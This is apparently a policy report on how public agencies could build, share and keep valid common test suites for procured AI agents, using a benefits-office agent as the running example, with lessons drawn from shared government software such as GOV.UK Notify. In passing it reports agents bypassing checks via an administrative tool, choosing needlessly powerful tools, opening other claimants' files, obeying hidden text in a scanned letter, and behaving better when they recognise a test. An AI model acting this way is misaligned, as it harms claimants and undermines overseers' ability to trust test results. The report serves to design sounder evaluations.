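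Results for the underlying model are a poor basis for choosing between agents. Across nine benchmarks, Hardy et al. found that rankings of complete systems, with a fixed model and fixed scaffolding, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Scores were much less reliable than rankings. An agency can therefore put more trust in a colleague's report that one product beat another on similar work than in the exact score of either.

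### How much the scaffolding matters

Published comparisons seem to conflict on how much scaffolding affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), also a coding benchmark, scaffolding explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%.

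Part of the disagreement comes from chance. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will get different ones right, and few studies measure how much the results vary. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three sets of scaffolding and repeated the runs with nothing changed. On a set of 45 hard coding tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffolding also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

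There were exceptions, and a buyer might have picked one of them. With one model, the OpenCode scaffolding scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other scaffoldings on the hard tasks. The cost of a run also varied with the scaffolding, by under 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another. An agency that borrows a result for the same model with different scaffolding could therefore badly misjudge its costs, even if the accuracy figure holds.

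Most of this evidence is about writing software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers serving simulated shop customers, which is closer to the work of a benefits office. GPT-4o completed 4 fewer of the 15 tasks when only the scaffolding changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score changed by 2 tasks in an identical rerun, so the test is too small to give a good estimate of the effect's size.

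Safety results also show small average effects with large exceptions. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three kinds of scaffolding changed the pooled score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. With this third kind, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

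Much of the drop occurred because the scaffolding left out the multiple-choice options when it split up the question, so the copies were answering a different question. Switching between multiple-choice and open answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Agencies that want to compare results therefore need the same scoring rules as well as the same tasks. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own safety test, which seems right for an agent that can act without approval. For an agent that only drafts, a short local check in addition to a shared result may be enough.

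The best argument for local testing is that the task accounts for a large share of the variance. If success depends mostly on the task, Agency A's 92% on housing claims is weak evidence of how well the same product would handle disability claims. FEMA staff had the same worry about using their damage model in new regions, and a ministry abroad also has to allow for differences in language.

### Instructions and permissions

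Agencies write their own instructions for the agents they buy, and small differences in wording can affect how well an agent performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on general assistance and simulated airline customer service. Most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although the newest models were modestly better.

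Improving the instructions can have a large effect too. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), researchers had agents reuse neuroscience data, then rewrote the instructions after seeing how the agents failed. Both the new instructions and newer models significantly raised the scores. An agency should therefore share its instructions along with its results if it can, so that a colleague who gets a lower score could check whether the wording was the cause.

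An agent's permissions change which failures are possible and can also change what it chooses to do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that had to enrol a student. When an ordinary enrolment tool returned a temporary server error, the agent switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the checks, although other ordinary tools were available.

Telling the agent to be careful helps only a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model chose unnecessarily powerful tools in 45.2% of cases on a benchmark designed to test such choices. An instruction that drew attention to privileges reduced this to 41.2%. Agency B, whose agent can alter records, therefore cannot assume that the agent will behave like Agency A's on claims that require no changes to records.

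### What updates do to a shared result

A new model version can score higher on average and still do worse on some tasks that the old version handled well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a newer version as reliably worse on a question if the chance of a correct answer had fallen significantly and by at least 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5's average score for following instructions was 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but it was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions.

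The next upgrade lowered that score by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points under marking that forgave small formatting errors. A caseworker might not notice such errors in a draft letter, but a database that expects an exact format might reject the agent's update. The questions involved no tools, so the study probably misses some of an upgrade's effects on an agent. For example, the new model may have to work from notes that the old one left in the agent's memory, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that the new model may interpret them differently.

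Scaffolding updates are frequent and do not reliably help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding tool on 50 tasks while keeping the model fixed. It found no significant improvement, and some early releases did better than later ones.

Agencies may never learn that a system has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "silent updates" for undisclosed changes that materially affect how a deployed system behaves, including changes to safety filters that leave the model untouched. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, though the version had not changed. That could be ordinary randomness, but an agency would need repeated runs to tell.

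Announced changes can also catch users unprepared. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that four in five migrations from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding. An agency that waits that long can no longer run the old version to compare it with the new one. How much notice a vendor owes depends partly on the contract.

### When a shared result should expire

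A shared result should stay valid only for the configuration it describes, and some changes to that configuration matter more than others. The rules below would suit the benefits agent.

| Change | What happens to the shared result | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void; known weaknesses stand as warnings | Full test of the new configuration, including any stored memory |
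| New tool that can alter records or send letters | Safety results void; results on draft quality may stand | Full safety test, short retest of drafts |
| Staff stop approving actions beforehand | Results that relied on approval void | Full test without the approval step |
| Redesign of how the agent divides up its work | Void | Full test |
| New benefit, law or language | Does not apply | New local test, using the shared suite where it fits |
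| Reworded instructions or a routine scaffolding release | Stands if the retest is clean | Short retest |
| New database connection or field format | Stands if the retest is clean | Short retest with empty and malformed fields |
| Tool or permission removed | Safety results stand | Short retest to check that the work still gets done |

*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes, with no exceptions for the riskier uses. That would be reasonable for Agency B's letters. Agency A, where a caseworker decides every claim, could keep the old version running while it tests the new one, if its contract allows.

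For the short retest, *RADE* (2026) recommends a fixed set of cases and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also measures drift as the share of cases in which the updated system chooses a different kind of outcome. For the benefits agent, the outcomes could be an award, a refusal, a request for documents or a referral. Someone has to check each change, because it may be an improvement. The measure also misses letters with the right outcome but the wrong content, so staff need to score correctness separately.

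To interpret drift, an agency needs to know how much the agent's answers vary between runs when the agent hasn't changed. Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun with every comparison, and agencies could do the same with every result they share. Suppose two runs of the unchanged agent disagree on 12 of 200 claims. If the updated agent disagrees with the old run on 15, staff can review those cases and keep the result. If it disagrees on 40, the agency should declare the result void and repeat the full test.

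A short retest catches only large problems. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Even 200 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which is not enough to renew a claim based on thousands of trials.

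Because vendors don't announce some updates, results also need an expiry date. Six months would be a sensible limit, with a rerun of the fixed set every month. The agencies can share the retesting too. If a common retest costs $20,000 and the vendor updates the product six times a year, ten agencies that each retest after every update would spend $1.2 million a year in total. If one agency ran each retest for all ten, the total would be $120,000.

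## How would a common test suite be built and kept valid?

Agencies could build most of a common test suite with free software, but they would have to write the tasks themselves. Keeping the suite valid is harder. Some tasks must stay hidden from vendors, and somebody has to replace tasks as they leak or go out of date. Whoever does this also needs enough money and independence to report a bad score for a popular product.

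### What published benchmarks lack

Rystrøm and colleagues drew six criteria for public-sector agent benchmarks from seven theories of automation and public administration, and found no benchmark that met all six. They used a language model to label the 1,304 papers, and adjusted its instructions until its labels for 54 of those papers were reasonably close to the ones they had assigned by hand.

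The final comparison started with 640 papers. Of these, 518 tested agents, 308 of the 518 used realistic tasks, and 94 of the 308 also linked the tasks into a process. Only eight of the 94 were about public-sector work, and none of those reported both cost and fairness. The eight cover courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so a benefits office could reuse little from them.

Some of the language model's labels are unreliable. Its agreement with the researchers on whether a benchmark follows a process was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and most of its errors were false positives. It labeled 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the researchers labeled 24%, so the survey may have missed a few candidates. But that would hardly change the conclusion, because only one of the 518 agent benchmarks reported both cost and fairness.

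A newer German benchmark is closer in subject matter. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 language models on summarising texts, answering questions and extracting topics, partly with material from German public administration. The models had no tools, so this isn't a test of agents either. But the researchers, who work at Germany's federal printing company, also tested the benchmark itself, and several of their results are useful to anyone building a suite.

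### Tasks and dummy tools

A suite for the benefits agent should cover the whole job. Rystrøm and colleagues note that researchers studying failed government algorithms, including the one behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. The suite should therefore include chasing missing documents and recording changes of address, roughly as often as caseworkers do them. Some tasks should depend on earlier ones, so that if the agent misreads a payslip, the mistake carries through to the award.

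Agencies could adapt tasks from closed cases, using fictional people and altered facts. A second caseworker should then solve each task without seeing the expected answer. If their answer differs from the expected one, the task may be badly written, or the law may be unclear. If the law is unclear, the task is worth keeping, with referral to a person as the correct answer.

To test fairness, the suite can include pairs of claims that differ only in a detail such as the claimant's name. Pairs are more informative than comparing average scores between groups, because a minority that makes up 5% of 400 test claims provides only 20 claims to average. The agencies would also have to agree on what counts as fair. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that equal performance across groups suits some uses, while other uses need a minimum standard for every group.

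The agent also needs a simulated database and mail system that behave like the real ones, faults included. In the invented incident of 19 October, the agent wrote to 212 claimants because a database field came back empty. A simulated database that always returns complete records would not have shown this problem. The simulated database should sometimes return an empty field, time out or return two claimants with the same name. The suite must restore the database before every run, or a record the agent altered in one run will affect the next. Each agency should also be able to apply its own permissions to the database.

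### Scoring outcomes and actions

In Task 118, a scoring program can check for the document request and the referral by comparing the final state of the database and outbox with the expected state. It should also examine the log of tool calls, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. For example, an agent that opens 40 other claimants' files before drafting a perfect letter should fail.

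Programs are bad at judging whether a letter is clear or faithful to the evidence, so test builders often use another language model as a judge. Dalerci and colleagues had three such judges score the same 200 answers on each of five measures. The judges' agreement reached the conventional threshold of 0.67 on only one measure, factual correctness in question answering. Scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

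This was partly because the judges applied different standards. Where they disagreed most about faithfulness to the source text, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score 90% of the time. It rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Human markers disagree about as much on such questions, so replacing the judge with a caseworker would not remove the disagreement. Agencies should score as much as possible with ordinary programs, use the same judge for the rest, and have caseworkers mark a sample.

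Somebody should also read the transcripts of what the agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 runs of agents on cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts for each task and model. Many of those transcripts are longer than 10,000 words, so an agency would need software to pick out the unusual ones. Staff should read some successful runs as well as failed ones, since a fault in the simulated database can cause either result.

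### Attacks, repeated runs and cost

Attack cases need many runs. The hidden text in Agency B's scanned letter misled the agent in 7 of 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends ten such letters has a 78% chance that at least one will work. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 90% chance of going undetected in five test runs and a 13% chance in 100.

Each attack should be paired with a harmless version, such as the same letter without the hidden text. Otherwise an agent that refers every scanned letter to a caseworker would get a perfect security score even though it saves no work.

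The cost of running an agent is easy to measure but can mislead a buyer who ignores the cost of its mistakes. Agency A's agent costs $0.38 per claim and gets 8% of drafts wrong. If fixing a wrong draft takes $15 worth of a caseworker's time, mistakes add $1.20 per claim, bringing the total to $1.58. A rival that costs $0.20 per claim but gets 12% of drafts wrong would cost $2.00 in total. The suite should therefore report both running costs and error rates, and let each agency enter its own staff costs.

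### The record that goes with a score

Another agency can use a score only if it knows how the tester got it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording this, developed with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, what settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also include the individual answers. A record for a procured agent needs a few more fields, mainly for the agent's tools and permissions. The record below expands the invented result for Agency A from the first section.

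| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suite | Version 3, with 200 practice claims that vendors may see and 200 secret claims |
| Tester | Agency A's own staff; the vendor gave access but did not see the secret claims |
| Date | 6 May; expires on 6 November or when the model version changes |
| Agent | Product release, model version and scaffolding release, with Agency A's instructions attached |
| Permissions | Database read only; a caseworker approves every letter |
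| Simulated faults | Empty field or timeout in 10% of database searches |
| Runs | Five per claim, with at most 40 tool calls each; 14 runs hit the limit and count as failures |
| Correct drafts | 1,840 of 2,000 runs (92%): 93% on practice claims, 91% on secret claims |
| Correct in all five runs | 344 of 400 claims (86%; 95% confidence interval 82% to 89%) |
| Weakest category | Handwritten evidence (81%) |
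| Forbidden actions | The agent opened another claimant's file in 3 runs |
| Scoring | Programs check facts and actions; a named judge model marks clarity; caseworkers re-marked 100 drafts |
| Average cost | $0.38 per claim |
| Not tested | Hidden instructions in scanned letters; languages other than English |
| Corrections | 12 May: staff re-marked nine drafts after finding an error in the date check; the old scores remain on file |

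The "not tested" field may be the most valuable. Anyone who read this record in August could see that nobody had tried the attack that Agency B found in September.

The confidence interval matters when an agency compares products. In Dalerci and colleagues' test of question answering, the top model's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of 15 others. An agency that saw only the ranking might pay extra for the top model and get no better performance. It would do better to treat all 16 as equally good at the task and choose on price or security.

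### Running the same test elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, publishes free software called *Inspect* that could make a suite portable. *Inspect* splits a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the benefits suite, the dataset would hold the fictional claims and expected outcomes, the solver would be the agent with its tools, and the scorer would be the marking program. Agency B could substitute its own agent without changing the dataset or scorer.

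Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and can run agents that other companies built, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Testers can cap the messages, time or money that a run uses. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage real systems. The UK AI Security Institute built its own sandboxing tools because existing ones were too limited. Some could run code securely but didn't let the agent use files or the internet.

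Inspect also produces much of the record automatically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide, each log includes the task, the model, its settings, every test item and the number of tokens used (the units of text that vendors usually charge for). If a tester corrects a score, the log can keep the old score, the tester's name and the reason for the change.

Other government institutions already use Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. But the institute warns that testers need more than the software. Somebody has to provide the computers, isolate untrusted code and track calls to the companies that supply the models. A small agency would struggle with this, so it makes sense for one public body to host the suite for many agencies.

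If the benefits agent runs only on the vendor's servers, Inspect can't swap the real database for a dummy one unless the vendor provides a way to connect the agent to the dummy tools. Agencies should require this in the contract before they sign it.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST standard numbered AI 200-2, takes a different approach to sharing test methods by helping each organisation design an assessment around its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers agents as well as simpler systems. An organisation tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", the pieces of what the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

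Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". A benefits agency might first decide that wrongful refusals are its main concern, then choose measures and write tasks for them, run the tests, and ask whether the results justify deploying the agent. Marks notes that NIST does not list standard tests for every system to pass, and that it warns against treating a benchmark score as the goal.

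That flexibility is sensible for a single buyer but makes pooling harder. Two agencies could both follow the framework and still get results that can't be compared. They could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed core of tasks and using NIST's method to design the local tests around it.

### How test items leak

Contamination lets a model score well by recalling the answers. It can happen when somebody posts test items online and a developer collects the page for training. Testing can also cause it, because a vendor that hosts the agent receives the tasks on its servers during every test run. An engineer may then fix the failures one by one without making the agent better at similar tasks.

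This is why OMB wants agencies to keep their test data from vendors, and why it helps that model suppliers can't see what agencies type into USAi. But an agency that tests a finished product on the vendor's own service has to rely on a contract term forbidding the vendor to keep or study the test traffic.

It is hard to tell how much damage leaks do in practice. Dalerci and colleagues compared rankings based on public data alone with rankings that also used their private data. Of the 39 models, 12 differed by at least five places in summarising and 16 in question answering. One private dataset had only 40 items, so some of these differences may be noise. The private items also came from German administration, which may have suited some models better, and the researchers had not checked whether any model had trained on the public data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the choice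 of data affects which model looks best, but weak evidence that models had trained on the public data.

### NIST's secret tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which started in July 2026, grades models on unreleased data. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party. Whoever contributes a dataset must also supply a task for it, and nobody else may have access to the data. NIST publishes the scores with each model's name, the task, the measure and the uncertainty.

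Anyone who accepts the rules of NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* can apply to take part. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact they are likely to have. NIST says it protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material.

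AITE does not yet test anything like the benefits agent. Its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). It started with results for a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets eventually. A benefits office could offer a set of scanned claim forms and learn which models read them best, but it would not learn what an agent does with a database and a mail tool.

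Taking part is also voluntary, so a vendor that expects a poor score can stay away. Governments that want a similar programme for the agents they buy should make testing a condition of bidding.

### Sharing a suite that has to stay secret

If each agency holding the secret tasks independently had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with ten agencies and 64% with 50. But agencies that never see any of the tasks can't judge whether the suite suits their work.

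The best compromise is to publish some tasks for practice and have one testing body keep the rest secret and run them. The practice tasks show vendors and agencies what the suite requires. For the secret tasks, an agency would send the testing body its agent's configuration and get back scores by category. If the agent does badly on handwritten evidence, for example, the testing body could write a similar task for the agency to study, without revealing the original.

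This design can also reveal contamination. The authors should write all the tasks together and then decide at random which to publish, so that the two sets are equally hard on average. Agency A's scores of 93% on practice claims and 91% on secret ones could easily differ by chance. If a later release scored 97% and 88%, the gap would be about three and a half standard errors, and the vendor would probably have tuned the agent to the practice tasks, deliberately or not.

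The secret core also needs regular replacement. Dalerci and colleagues mention a proposal called PeerBench, in which testers keep their data secret and continuously update it. For the benefits suite, the testing body could retire a quarter of the secret claims each year and publish them as new practice material. It should run the same agent once on both the old and new sets, so that it doesn't mistake harder claims for a worse product. If each new claim costs $500 in caseworkers' time, replacing 50 a year would cost $25,000, about 6% of the $400,000 assumed earlier for the common test.

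### When an agent recognises a test

Keeping the tests secret doesn't help if the agent can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Testers already treat this as a practical problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Analysis* page lists evaluation awareness, along with refusals and misconfigured environments, among the issues that reviewing transcripts can reveal. The list doesn't show how common evaluation awareness is among agents that do office work.

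A crude simulation makes it easier for an agent to tell that it is being tested. Claimants called "Test Person 7", round sums of money and an empty outbox are all clues. Caseworkers could check the simulation by trying to tell its cases from real ones. If they can do it easily, the agent probably can too.

Testers can also search the transcripts for remarks by the agent that it is being tested, and score those runs separately. If the agent sends no unauthorised letters in those runs but sends some in the others, the overall score understates how often it would send them in real use. A transcript without such remarks is weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, because the agent may not write down everything that affects its choices, and the vendor may not release all of the agent's written reasoning.

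A better check is to run the agent on copies of live claims, with its letters and database changes blocked, and compare its behaviour on them with its test results. Privacy rules would probably prevent an agency from sharing those claims, but it could share how large any difference was.

### Would everyone have the same blind spot?

One objection to a common suite is that every agency would miss the same flaws. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If three agencies run independent tests and share the results, the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the agencies all rely on one common test, the chance is 20%.

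The objection is correct, but those numbers exaggerate it. Three teams of testers are unlikely to be independent, since they read the same research and may use the same software. Suppose nobody thinks to look for one flaw in ten, and each test misses about 11% of the rest. Each test still misses 20% of all flaws, but about 10% of flaws now get past all three. Three separate tests would then halve the risk of missing a flaw, but cost three times as much as one.

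The benefit also depends on agencies sharing their results. Three agencies that test separately and don't share results each miss 20% of flaws, the same as they would with a common test.

Agencies can get much of the benefit by adding small tests of their own to the common suite. Suppose each of the three spends a few days inventing new attacks and has a 60% chance of missing a given flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that the common suite and all three agencies miss it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4.3%. The real figure would be higher, for the reason above, but local testing is still worth paying for. Agencies should use it to cover what the common suite leaves out, and should avoid using the same judge model for everything.

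No test suite can answer every question about a tool, such as whether it will save staff time. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped staff in Colorado gather facts for benefit claims. Staff liked the tool and did better with it than they had in the past, but they were no faster than the control group. A suite could have shown that the tool's output was accurate, and the agency might still have bought it in the mistaken belief that it would save time.

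### Who should run the suite?

Ho and colleagues argue that the two main problems in organising AI evaluation are independence and resources. Agencies are poorly placed to grade their own purchases. After a 1993 law required US agencies to set performance goals, some learned to choose goals they could easily meet. Ho and colleagues also found that the Department of Homeland Security had reported beating every target for a system that flags suspicious travellers and cargo, although none of the targets measured its accuracy or false alarms.

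Vendors have an even clearer conflict of interest. GSA has the technical staff and the contacts, but it also negotiates the government's deals with AI companies and charges agencies for USAi, so a bad score for a popular model could be awkward. A standards institute such as NIST or a publicly funded non-profit would be a better choice. Ho and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run rigorous trials of social programmes.

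A testing body that is independent of vendors is still exposed to political change. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations across government from 2015 onwards, but Ho and colleagues report that it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. CAISI's focus shifted towards competitiveness and national security when the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. NIST had piloted a programme to test AI applications in realistic settings, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that it was continuing. NIST is still working on measurement, as AITE and the new draft standard show. However, a suite that agencies rely on for years needs a firmer basis than an executive order, which the next president can withdraw.

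A common test suite also needs its own income. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff, according to Ho and colleagues. A levy on agent contracts could provide that income. If ten agencies each spent $4 million a year on agents, a 1% levy would raise $400,000. The vendor should not choose the tester or pay it directly. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that independent auditors report more truthfully, including an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India.

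Whoever writes the tasks has some power over policy. The writers of a benefits suite have to decide which claims should be refused, and a government that wanted fewer awards could mark generous readings of the law as errors. The risk is greater when a suite tests values. Dalerci and colleagues measured how positively models wrote about German constitutional values such as freedom and equality. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had the second-highest score when a language model did the marking, but one of the ten lowest when a specially trained classifier did it. An official who wanted a particular model to pass or fail could choose the marking method accordingly.

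The testing body should publish its categories, its marking rules and the reasons for every change, but not the secret tasks. A board with members from several agencies and from outside government should approve the changes. Tests of political values should have their own module and score, so that a foreign ministry can use the rest of the suite without adopting another country's views.

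## What does the reuse of government code and digital services show?

Governments have reused each other's software for years, and their experience suggests how a shared test suite might fare. Copying the software was often quick and cheap, but maintaining it was harder. Australia and the US both shut down their copies of a successful British messaging service, although the software worked and agencies wanted to use it.

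Governments have three main ways to share software. One government can copy another's code and maintain its own version. A public body can run one service for everybody. Or several governments can own the software together and pay one team to develop it. Governments can also combine these models, as Canada did when it copied the British code and used it to run a central service for its own departments.

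### One service for the whole public sector

GOV.UK Notify lets British public bodies send emails, texts and letters without building their own systems. The Government Digital Service, a central software team, created it in 2015. More than 11,000 public services now use it, and it has sent 12 billion messages since May 2016, according to the Government Digital Service's *More than a helpdesk* (2026).

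The team that builds Notify also answers its users' questions, about 33 a day. At one point nearly 10% were requests to add an organisation's logo and colours to its emails. The team built a feature that let users do this themselves, and the share fell below 1%.

The Cabinet Office expected Notify to save £175 million over five years, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office sets out savings projections for GOV.UK Notify*. The forecast came from a department with an interest in the service's success, but even a fraction of that saving would be a good return.

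Notify is unusual in Britain. According to Computer Weekly, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that most public bodies build and maintain their own services because they have few ways to contract them from each other. The review identified this as a root cause of poor digital services. Agencies would face the same obstacle if one of them offered to test AI agents for the rest.

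### Three copies and two closures

The Government Digital Service published Notify's code for anyone to reuse. The Canadian Digital Service had a test copy running within days in 2019, according to Public Digital's *The international reach of UK's Notify service* (2023), written by the Canadian team's former head of product. The Canadian team mainly added support for both English and French. It also drew on the way Australia's version handled time zones (Canadian Digital Service, 2019), so improvements moved between copies as well as from the original.

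Australia's DTA built its copy with four people in eight weeks. GSA began its own, Notify.gov, in the 2023 financial year. The table compares the four services. Its figures come from the sources above and from the Canadian Digital Service's *Powered by CDS*, iTnews' *DTA kills last of platform pilots as focus shifts to myGov rebuild* and GSA's *The Story of Notify.gov* (2025).

| | UK | Canada | Australia | US |
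|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Over 11,000 services | 929 services in 61 departments | 130 agencies at its peak | 13 partners |
| Messages sent | 12 billion | 329 million by March 2026 | No figure | Over 400,000 |
| Reported cost or saving | Forecast saving of £35 million a year | As little as $4,000 a month at launch | A$150,000 to build | US$4 million a year to run |
| What became of it | Still running | Still running | Retired | Closed in June 2025 |

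The costs are not comparable. Canada's $4,000 a month almost certainly excludes the team's salaries, while the American figure covers a service with about six federal staff as well as contractors.

The Australian copy cost A$150,000, and more than 100 agencies took up the offer of free use within three months. The DTA retired it anyway, during a restructuring in which the DTA lost most of its role in running services. It left the code online and told agencies to build their own. If all 130 agencies had done so at the original price, they would have spent A$19.5 million.

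In the same restructuring, the DTA stopped maintaining a library of shared design code. More than 100 government sites and services were using it, and no official body remained to fix its faults, according to iTnews' *DTA abandons open source govt design system*.

GSA had more trouble with the code itself. Its team wanted a simple tool for sending texts but had copied a mature product that also handled emails and letters. Removing the unwanted features took far more work than expected. According to the Digital Service Network's *Simplifying How Government Communicates with the Public*, the British code also assumed a single time zone and the UK's financial year. Its built-in agreements and billing did not meet US legal requirements. GSA's team concluded that reusing individual components would have been much more useful than copying the whole application.

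Notify.gov was also expensive for its size. If it cost $4 million a year throughout its year and a half of use, each message cost about $15. The cost per message would have fallen as more agencies joined, because the team had already taken on nearly three times as many partners without growing.

GSA estimated that one shared service could avoid $350 million a year in duplicate spending. It said this was roughly 400 times the running cost, but the correct figure is about 88 times. GSA also assumed that each agency would otherwise have built its own version, though many would probably have bought a commercial service or kept sending letters.

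Congress had not required Notify.gov, and it did not fit the new leadership's priorities in 2025. After staff cuts, the team decided it could no longer run the service securely and recommended closing it. GSA did not give the awkward code or the cost as its reason for the closure. *Sunsetting Notify.gov*, the official notice, gives 9 June 2025 as the end date. The Digital Service Network has since reported that the service is resuming but has not given a date.

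Canada's copy has lasted longest. The Canadian Digital Service attributes this to stable core funding, which lets it pay for permanent teams instead of projects. This is its own explanation, but it is consistent with the other two cases, where the team behind the service lost its staff or its mandate even though agencies still wanted the service.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Evaluation of the Canadian Digital Service*, which covers the service's early years, found that shared platforms reached further than projects with single departments. The service had no power to make departments change, so adopting its messaging tool was their choice. The pandemic greatly increased demand.

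Even this copy may not have a secure future. In September 2026 Canada's prime minister announced a new agency that will absorb functions of the Canadian Digital Service. In GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada*, a former leader of the service warns that its best people could leave during the merger.

Singapore has used two of the three models. Its in-house team Open Government Products runs central services such as FormSG, a tool for building online forms, and publishes the code. GovTech, the government's technology agency, published code from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app in 2020. Australia built its COVIDSafe app on that code and retired it in 2022.

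### Software with several owners

X-Road is software that lets separate government databases exchange data securely. Estonia and Finland founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) in June 2017 to develop it, according to The Baltic Course's *Estonia and Finland establish nonprofit for developing X-Road* (2017). The institute is a non-profit based in Tallinn. Iceland became the third member in June 2021 under the three governments' *Adherence Agreement* (2021), which amended the founding agreement. Iceland now holds two seats on the institute's board, according to Digital Iceland's *Iceland attends NIIS meeting in Tallin* (2025).

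Governments can also join as partners without becoming members. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein signed a partnership agreement in February 2025, according to NIIS. NIIS describes the Faroe Islands inconsistently, as a co-owner in its *Press kit* but as a partner in its *X-Road joins Europe's tech sovereignty catalogue*.

The institute is still developing X-Road after eight years, and released a test version of its next generation in October 2025. One likely reason is that its members need their systems to stay compatible. The founders wanted to improve data exchange between Estonia and Finland, which would be difficult if each country changed the software separately. The national versions of Notify can diverge without causing problems, because Canadian text messages don't have to pass through the British system.

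A shared test resembles X-Road in this respect, because two governments can compare scores only if their tasks and marking rules stay the same.

### A duty to share code

The US government has used rules to try to make agencies share code. OMB's 2016 source-code policy required agencies to share new custom code with each other. A three-year pilot also required them to release at least 20% of it to the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Federal Source Code Policy*. Congress evidently thought this was not enough, since it then passed the *SHARE IT Act*, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

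The Act requires agencies to store custom code in a public or private repository, give federal employees a way to access it, and publish a description of it. Agencies that pay contractors to write software must obtain the rights other agencies need to use and modify it. According to the US health department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties apply to code created on or after 21 July 2025. Congress authorised no extra money for these duties.

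The results so far are hard to see. The government's status page, *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories*, marks all of the roughly 60 agencies it lists as "Not yet reported", including GSA, whose staff run the page. An official looking for another agency's code would get no help from it. Agencies may have done work that the page doesn't show. The Department of the Interior has signed a policy to carry out the Act, and the health department has a standard format for describing its code. GAO must report on the Act's implementation by 23 December 2026.

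Part of an evaluation suite would probably fall under the Act. A dummy database and a scoring program for the benefits agent look like custom code if federal staff write them, or if a contractor writes them at public expense. The tasks are less clearly covered, because the Act defines source code as computer commands, and a task such as a fictional benefit claim is mostly text.

The Act also excludes commercial software and the scripts that configure it. An agency might therefore have to share the program that scored its agent but not the settings the agent used in the test, even though another buyer would need both.

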